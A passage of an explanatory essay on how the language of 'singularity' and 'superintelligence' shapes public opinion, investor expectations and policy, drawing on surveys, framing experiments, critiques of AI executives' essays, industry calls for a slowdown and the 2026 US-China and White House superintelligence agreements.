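Opinion is more balanced elsewhere, with Ipsos finding almost as many people excited about AI as nervous across the 32 countries it surveyed, and many who were both. On average, people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited, while those in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. Among all respondents, 54% said AI products had already changed their lives in the past three to five years, and 66% expected AI to have a greater impact on their daily lives in the next three to five. People can expect AI to change their lives without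 expecting anything like a singularity.

Experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public is. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center asked both groups how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. According to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56% of the experts expected a positive impact, compared with 17% of the public. About half of the public (51%) were more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of the experts. The Next Web (2026) dates the public figures to 2024, so the recent acceleration in AI may have changed the gap.

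Experts know more about AI, but many also earn their living from it, and the survey doesn't show which of these makes them hopeful. The gap between experts and the public is also about whether AI will be good, not how powerful it will become. Someone who expects superintelligence soon might be hopeful or afraid, and someone who thinks chatbots are useless might worry that they will fill the internet with rubbish.

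Todd's scoring of past forecasts showed that the public has underestimated the pace of AI progress. This is compatible with Pew's finding that most people think AI is moving too fast, because that opinion is about how fast they want it to move.

### Does describing AI differently change minds?

Surveys show what people think while the language is in use. To find out whether the language changes their views, researchers have to show different descriptions to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers.

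The best such evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It tested a common complaint, that stories about AI destroying humanity divert attention from the harm it does now, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The three online experiments, run in 2024, had 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

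Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both experiments that used that scale. On a ten-point scale, the effect was too small to be reliable after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses. Without that correction, three or four hypotheses would pass the usual statistical test by luck even if all 69 were false.

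The experiments did not consistently show that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.4 points lower out of ten, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. People in every group thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones.

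This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both dangers, but weaker evidence about institutions. A person can give one danger a high score without lowering the other's, but space on a newspaper's front page is limited, and a parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for biased hiring software. The experiments also measured the effect of only a few headlines, and years of repetition might have a larger effect or make people stop listening.

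Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, looked at whether messages about AI get people to act. They argue that messages centred on human extinction have not led to lasting public engagement. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, see no connection with their own lives, and underestimate exponential growth. For example, someone who sees a quantity grow from 1 to 2 to 4 may add 2 each time and expect 10 three steps later, when continued doubling would give 32. They add that concern rises more when messages mention jobs, relationships or mental health, and their own message tests support this.

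That fits Pew's surveys, in which expectations of job losses have grown while general concern has not. It also suggests that "singularity" is a poor word for mobilising the public, because the idea is abstract, exponential and remote from daily life.

None of these experiments varied the word "singularity", and no published study appears to have done so. Hoes and Gilardi, for example, varied the kind of risk they described. Claims that the word frightens people or lulls them are therefore guesses. A direct test would give everyone the same facts about METR's findings at Anthropic and change only the headline, so that some read "The singularity has begun" and others "AI is improving about twice as fast at one company". Researchers could then compare how soon each group expected superintelligence and whether they thought governments could still affect it.

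### What do investors gain from bold claims?

Investors who buy shares in an AI company are paying mostly for sales it has not yet made. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes what they rely on using the sociologist Jens Beckert's term "fictional expectations", meaning accounts of the future that people treat as knowledge because real knowledge is not available. These accounts can help create the technologies they describe.

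Figures in *Beyond the AI hype*, a Centre for Future Generations guide for policymakers, show how much a company's value can depend on expectations. Software companies were worth about 12 times their annual revenue, while OpenAI, which expected revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024, was worth about 46 times its revenue. At the same valuation, OpenAI would need about $14 billion in revenue to match the ratio for software companies. Its annualised revenue passed that level in 2025. Investors who believed what seemed an extravagant story were therefore right about sales, though not necessarily about profits.

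The Centre for Future Generations describes "AI washing", in which businesses with little or no connection to AI present themselves as AI companies, and says past studies show that this works on investors. This is a reason to distrust vague claims by companies in general. But it does not show that investors pay extra for the word "singularity", and OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike those businesses, do work on AI.

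Marcus thinks outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job and agrees with an entrepreneur who called the recent singularity talk public relations. The timing gives this some support. In early November 2026, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the biggest such sale ever, according to ETV Bharat. Less than three weeks earlier, its co-founder Jack Clark had told the IMF audience that "the singularity is here."

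However, financial interest is a poor predictor of who uses the word "singularity". Huang sells the chips that a singularity would run on, yet he dismisses the idea. Marcus himself says Musk has been making such claims since 2017, through many changes in his businesses, so no single share sale explains them. Bostrom, a philosopher, also takes the idea seriously. A speaker's financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it does not show whether the claim is false.

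Barkett examined the sales-pitch explanation in two essays from the autumn of 2024, a short one by Altman and one about ten times as long by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Both essays, Barkett finds, use the same four moves:

- The writer denies being a prophet, then prophesies.
- AGI appears as the next step in human history, so its arrival seems inevitable.
- The writer admits real risks but fits them into an optimistic story.
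- The writer's company seems essential to a good outcome, although the essay does not present it as a business.

Barkett accepts that presenting AI progress as inevitable supports the share price and that talk of helping humanity keeps regulators friendly. But Barkett thinks the essays also establish company heads as the people entitled to speak for humanity's technological future. The two companies compete and have reason to sound different, so Barkett attributes the resemblance partly to their similar positions. Two essays are a small sample, and Barkett concedes that imitation could explain some of the resemblance. Close reading also cannot show whether any investor or official believed the essays.

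### Why would a salesman ask for a slowdown?

Some of the same people have asked the industry to slow down, which counts against the view that their language is only a sales pitch. Amodei urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI was driving recent advances. Altman supported his proposal to place independent evaluators inside the leading companies and give them access similar to that of employees. In November OpenAI called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people.

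An AI company's warning can also advertise its product, because it implies that the product is extremely powerful. But this is risky for the company, because the warning also encourages governments to regulate and shows cautious customers and investors that the company itself is worried.

A speaker's willingness to give something up is better evidence of sincerity than the warning itself. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, according to the news agency ANI, but Amodei's other two steps depend on coordination within the industry and between countries. Opening the company to outsiders is a real sacrifice, though a much smaller one than falling behind a rival. Refusing to slow down alone doesn't show whether a company is sincere, because it could give the same reason whether it wants everyone to slow down or has no intention of slowing down itself.

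In November, ETV Bharat set Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown beside METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled. The comparison does not show that he broke his word, because the acceleration began eleven months before the essay and METR finished its investigation less than seven weeks after it. Amodei may have called for a slowdown because he could see the acceleration in his own company. Growth in Anthropic's models over the following year will be a better test of whether he kept his word.

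### "Super intelligence" in official names

The vocabulary entered official documents in September 2026. On 25 September, after a summit between President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios and Reuters reported that the United States said both countries had agreed to the term, while Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it. In its statement the next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

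Four days after the American announcement, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

*WHO and artificial intelligence* distinguishes "strong" accounts of AI, which include the singularity, superintelligence and existential risk, from "weak" ones, which describe particular applications. Policy documents often switch between them. The accord's name suggests a strong account, but its contents fit a weak one, since auditors and board committees would suit a company whose AI never became superintelligent. The same is true of the incident channel, which would have been useful after July's attack on Hugging Face, even though that attack didn't require superintelligence.

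That attack also makes it hard to show that the language led to the policy. Two governments had a good reason to discuss AI incidents that autumn, whatever anyone called the technology. The word may have helped by making the subject seem important enough for heads of state, but no evidence shows what they would have done without it.

Public opinion is also a poor guide to what the vocabulary has done, because Americans surveyed about AI regulation were probably judging the president as much as the technology. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and people who lean towards them, but fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The Next Web reports that by March 2025, soon after Trump returned to office, Republicans already had more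 trust in the United States to regulate AI than Democrats did.

People have long disputed whether strong language leads officials to prepare or to give up, and there is little direct evidence either way. In its guide, the Centre for Future Generations argues for preparation. It accepts that many doubts about AI are justified, but thinks people who dismiss AI underestimate how soon it could transform society, possibly within years. Officials who expect another passing fad will not hire experts or write rules in time. The Centre also insists that AI's effects remain "in our hands", so its case for urgency does not depend on those effects being inevitable.

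Critics worry that this language makes AGI seem inevitable. Barkett argues that when AGI seems to be history's next stage, people never discuss other possibilities, such as slower development or control by different institutions. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* similarly holds that hype helps govern AI by limiting what people can say about the future.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because different metaphors imply different policies. Being in the "foothills" of a singularity implies that people still have time to choose a direction, while being past an event horizon implies that they don't. A government that took Altman's 2025 event horizon metaphor literally would see no point in the limits that OpenAI proposed in 2026. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that AI development could "by default" accelerate further, which is a more helpful phrase because people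 can change a default.

Fatalism could also spread without anyone believing in a law of nature. The chip executives Mody describes kept to Moore's law because each believed the others were committed to it. Similarly, an AI company or government that expects its rivals to race will race as well. Calling the outcome inevitable strengthens that expectation on every side. An agreement to slow down would have to weaken it, so each side would need some way to check what the others were doing.
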